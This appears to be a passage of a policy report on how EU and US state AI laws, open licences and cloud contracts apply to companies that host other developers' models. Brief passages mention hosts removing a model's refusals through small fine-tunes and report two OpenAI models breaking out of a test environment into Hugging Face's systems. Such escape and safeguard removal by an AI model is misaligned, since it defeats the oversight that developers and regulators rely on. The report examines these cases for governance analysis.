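| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign | Not covered | Covered only through the developer's duty to secure the model | Not covered |
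| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers that train the largest models | Not covered | Not covered | Covers developers' false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Apache 2.0 licence | Anyone who copies or changes the files | Allowed, but anyone who passes on changed files must mark them | Allowed | Gives no general right to use the developer's trademarks |

A customer who pays for one model and gets another would have to rely on general law, such as the rules on breach of contract and false advertising. The California and New York laws expressly leave other legal duties in place.

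### When a host becomes a provider under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a developer that uploads a model to another company's download site, and count the developer rather than the site as the provider. By the same reasoning, an independent host that downloads a model and sells access to it should not count as the provider, because it neither developed the model nor made it available first.

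A host can become a provider without changing the model. If the developer has clearly prohibited distributing or using the model in the EU, a company that still builds it into a product for European users takes on the provider's duties.

Otherwise, the Commission considers a host that modifies a model to be a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

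That is a very high threshold. For many language models, the Commission estimates training computation as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A host that trained all the same parameters further would cross the threshold only after another 5 trillion tokens. Qi and colleagues removed most of a smaller model's refusals with 100 harmful examples. At 500 tokens per example and ten passes through the data, that would be 500,000 tokens, or one ten-millionth of the threshold. Ordinary quantization needs almost no computation by comparison, and a new system prompt, template or hook involves no training at all.

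A host that doesn't know how much computation the developer used, and can't estimate it, must use a fixed threshold instead, which for the most capable models is a third of 10²⁵ operations. If the developer had used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the fixed threshold would be 50 times lower than the ordinary one, so a developer's secrecy can subject its hosts to a stricter threshold.

The legal effect of quantization depends on who does it. When the developer rounds the weights, or another company does so on its behalf, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the developer has to keep its documentation up to date. When an unrelated host makes an identical file, the one-third test applies and the host almost certainly has no duties as a provider.

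The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when their computation exceeds the one-third threshold. A stricter reading is arguable, because the Commission calls this test "indicative" and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model, including its systemic risk. Erasing the refusal direction from a highly capable model takes little computation but could greatly increase the risk of misuse. The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could adopt the stricter reading, but a host has little reason to expect that now.

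The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, and requires the model's provider to assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. For open weights, this presumably includes the risk that hosts will remove the model's refusals, which OpenAI anticipated when it tested a version of gpt-oss that it had deliberately made dangerous.

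The 70-billion-parameter model in the example takes fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, as do the much smaller models in most of the quantization experiments. If a volunteer's 4-bit build of such a model stops refusing harmful requests, the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models probably don't require anyone to test it.

### Enforcement in Europe so far

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, such as the Llama models in the first endpoint audit, have until August 2027 to comply.

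The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers whose models have systemic risk got extra questions. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their security practices.

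Complaint procedures mostly let hosts complain about developers. The AI Office has opened a channel for companies that build on other firms' models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that these companies can complain if a model's provider falls short on documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. There is also a public complaint tool, but a developer could use it against a host that served its model badly only if the host had broken a rule that the AI Office enforces.

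A host that runs its own chatbot has separate duties as the provider of an AI system. Since August 2026, it has had to tell people they are talking to an AI. It also has to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, with a deadline of December 2 for systems already on the market. Neither duty requires the host to say which build produced an answer.

### The code of practice and other people's machines

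Developers can voluntarily use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may choose other suitable methods. The safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems.

Under that chapter, a developer must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against unauthorised release, access and theft throughout the model's life. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* adds that the chapter covers insider threats. When a closed model runs on a cloud platform, much of that infrastructure belongs to the cloud company. Anthropic can't guard Amazon's data centres, so it presumably has to get security commitments from Amazon by contract. If Amazon broke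 them, the AI Office would have to pursue Anthropic, which would in turn have to pursue Amazon.

These security duties are mainly about confidentiality, so they wouldn't stop a cloud company from quietly switching to a 4-bit build.

Developers also have to report serious incidents. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic's routing and compiler faults in 2025 probably fit neither description.

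### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws have nearly the same definitions. A "frontier developer" is a person who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

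| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with published frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after the developer discovers it | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
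| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6.

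A host does not become a frontier developer under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) by using a few GPU-hours to train an adapter for a frontier model. Further training counts towards the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power to train the model.

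The laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which is what a host does, but the duties that use this word apply only to frontier developers. Google trains frontier models and also hosts Claude. A frontier developer has to report incidents involving "its" models, so Google's reporting duty seems to cover Gemini but not the copies of Claude on its cloud.

Few changes to an inference stack would count as critical safety incidents. Stealing a model's weights, or accessing or modifying them without authorisation, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A host that edits the refusals out of an open model is usually allowed to modify it under the licence, and adding a hook or a new system prompt doesn't modify the weights. If the altered model then helped someone cause a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage,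 the developer might have to report that harm. Grok's antisemitic posts and the theft of credentials through LiteLLM would apparently have fallen well short of that threshold.

The deadlines also depend on when the developer finds out. Suppose an intruder at a cloud company alters a frontier model's weights and someone is injured as a result. The cloud company discovers the link immediately but tells the developer 20 days later. In California, the developer could wait until day 35 to report it, and in New York until day 23. Neither law requires the cloud company to report the incident itself, though it could use the channels that both states must provide for reports from the public. In *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, Shumaker expects the new reporting deadlines to affect vendor contracts and incident planning, so developers may start requiring prompt notice from their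 hosts.

One provision of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* could be read to cover hosts. It lets the state act against "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement. But the Act doesn't define "large frontier model" and requires the statement only from large frontier developers, so a court would probably apply the provision to them alone. The Act also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. That could be a host, but the Act contains no penalty aimed at the host's conduct.

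Illinois's audits examine whether a large developer follows its own published safety framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. The framework must describe how the developer secures its "unreleased" weights. That probably includes a closed model's weights on a cloud company's machines, so an auditor might ask what the cloud company has promised. An auditor would have no similar reason to examine an independent host of open weights.

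These laws also define risk in terms of developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, a catastrophic risk must arise from a frontier developer's own development, storage, use or deployment of a model. California's whistleblower protections likewise restrict frontier developers, so an engineer at an independent host who noticed someone disabling a model's safeguards would have to rely on more general employment law.

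California's definitions may change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The Legislature asked the department to keep the definitions focused on well-resourced developers at the frontier, so these reviews seem unlikely to extend them to hosts.

### What open licences can require

A licence can bind a host directly, but developers of open models have an incentive to leave safety conditions out. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk from preparing documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone freely obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Meta's Llama licences would probably fail this test because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission,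 and the European Commission rules out restrictions based on the number of users.

The Commission allows safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria. A ban on using a model for weapons research could therefore qualify, but a ban on removing refusals, or on quantizing the model without testing it, probably would not, because it would restrict modification. The exemption isn't available for models with systemic risk, so their developers would lose nothing by including such a ban.

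Even a permitted safety term may not carry over to modified versions of a model. The Commission expects people to be able to distribute those versions under different terms, including closed ones, unless the original licence requires the same terms. If it doesn't, a volunteer could quantize the model and publish the new build without the safety term.

The Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss doesn't require hosts to keep any safeguards, but anyone who passes on modified files must mark them as changed. A volunteer who uploads a 4-bit build therefore has to mark it. A host that keeps the build on its own servers and sells only the replies doesn't pass on any files, so it doesn't have to tell its customers about the change.

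A developer that discovers a breach can threaten legal action, but it can't switch off the host's copy of the model. Breaches can also be hard to discover, as the endpoint audits showed.

### What cloud contracts can require

The developer of a closed model has more leverage because a cloud company needs the developer's permission to sell the model. The arrangements described earlier divide responsibility differently.

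| Arrangement | Safeguards the host has to keep | Who can monitor for misuse | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Anthropic's own service | Those in Anthropic's own policies | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's rules on retention and review | AWS | AWS directly, and Anthropic as far as its contract allows |
| Claude on the Pentagon's isolated networks | Those that the customer has accepted by contract | The Pentagon and its contractors | The Pentagon, though Anthropic can withhold new versions |
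| gpt-oss on an independent host | None under its Apache licence | The host, if it chooses to | The host |

AWS monitors Bedrock for misuse and also earns money from its customers' traffic. It has good reasons to remove dangerous users, including its reputation and its relationship with Anthropic. But Anthropic would find it difficult to check how well AWS's reviewers do their work. A contract can give a developer the right to audit the host or end the agreement, though ending it would also cut off the platform's honest customers.

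### Disclosing and testing each build

None of the laws described here requires a host to name its build, test it or report a fault to customers. Some companies and researchers have proposed or built partial remedies, most of them voluntary.

A number-format label like those on OpenRouter takes a host almost no effort to provide, since the host should know which file it loaded. But a host can choose "unknown", and even an accurate "4-bit" label doesn't identify a build. Kadadekar and Kaya got very different results from 4-bit versions of the same model. A hash of the file would be more precise, although a dishonest host could publish the hash of one build and run another. Disclosure would still help because auditors would have a definite claim to test, and customers would have grounds for a complaint if the claim were false. It also works for weights that developers have already released.

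Kaya's paired test takes few resources to check a build of a small model, but a small host may not have enough memory to run the 16-bit original of a very large model even once. This is a serious objection to requiring every host to run the test. However, many hosts download the same files, so they could reuse the results if the person who made the build tested it and published the results with its hash.

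Imamura's signed test certificates would make such results harder to fake. But the certificates need suitable hardware and would have to cover the system prompt and chat template as well as the weights.

### Certifying hosts

Moonshot AI's verifier for its Kimi models is the closest thing to a certification scheme for hosts of an open model. A large host can afford a full run, but running equivalent tests for dozens of models would be a heavy burden for a small host.

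Moonshot also sells its own access to Kimi, so it is judging its competitors. A developer in that position could favour partners or choose tests that suit its own hardware. Publishing the tests reduces this danger because hosts can run them and dispute bad results, but it also lets a dishonest host prepare for the questions. An independent tester with secret questions would avoid both problems, but someone would have to pay for it. Whoever runs the scheme would also need to add tests of refusal.

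The Proof of Cloud Alliance's joint register certifies machines rather than software builds. Several members share the decision to certify, so it is harder for one company to exclude a rival, but a small host may struggle to arrange the inspection.

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter, summarised by Uuk, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They object that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results, which they argue would benefit European companies. The proposal concerns developers, but evaluators who could reproduce a developer's safety results would also have much of what they need to test a host's copy of the model.

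### Attested key release for the most capable models

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose attested key release, which, unlike the other proposals, can prevent a host from running an unapproved build, provided the hardware is not compromised. It usually slows a well-tuned server only slightly.

Key release can't control weights that anyone can already download. Its supporters can argue that it covers the weights whose theft would matter most, because the most capable models are closed. That argument will weaken as open models improve, since safeguards on today's best closed model won't restrict an equally capable open model released later.

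The proposal also concentrates power. The developer decides which software may run, and the chip makers decide which hardware counts as genuine. A small host might be unable to afford approved machines, and a customer could lose access if the developer refused to release a key. The Pentagon dispute shows how seriously a government can take that possibility. Developers could reduce this risk by promising in the contract to keep releasing keys for a fixed period, or by letting an independent party hold them. Either arrangement would make it harder for the developer to act quickly against a compromised host.

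### Reporting incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, which gave advocates of faster reporting a prominent example. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, 高 reports. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint was about a developer, but a regulator that relies on developers' reports will learn even later about a fault that only a host can see.

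Hosts can already report voluntarily through the states' public channels. Mandatory reporting would add little work for a host that has found a fault, but many small hosts lack the tests and staff to find one. The state laws limit a similar burden on developers by applying most duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The same threshold for hosts would cover the large cloud companies but exclude most independent hosts and resellers, including those that did worst in the endpoint audits.
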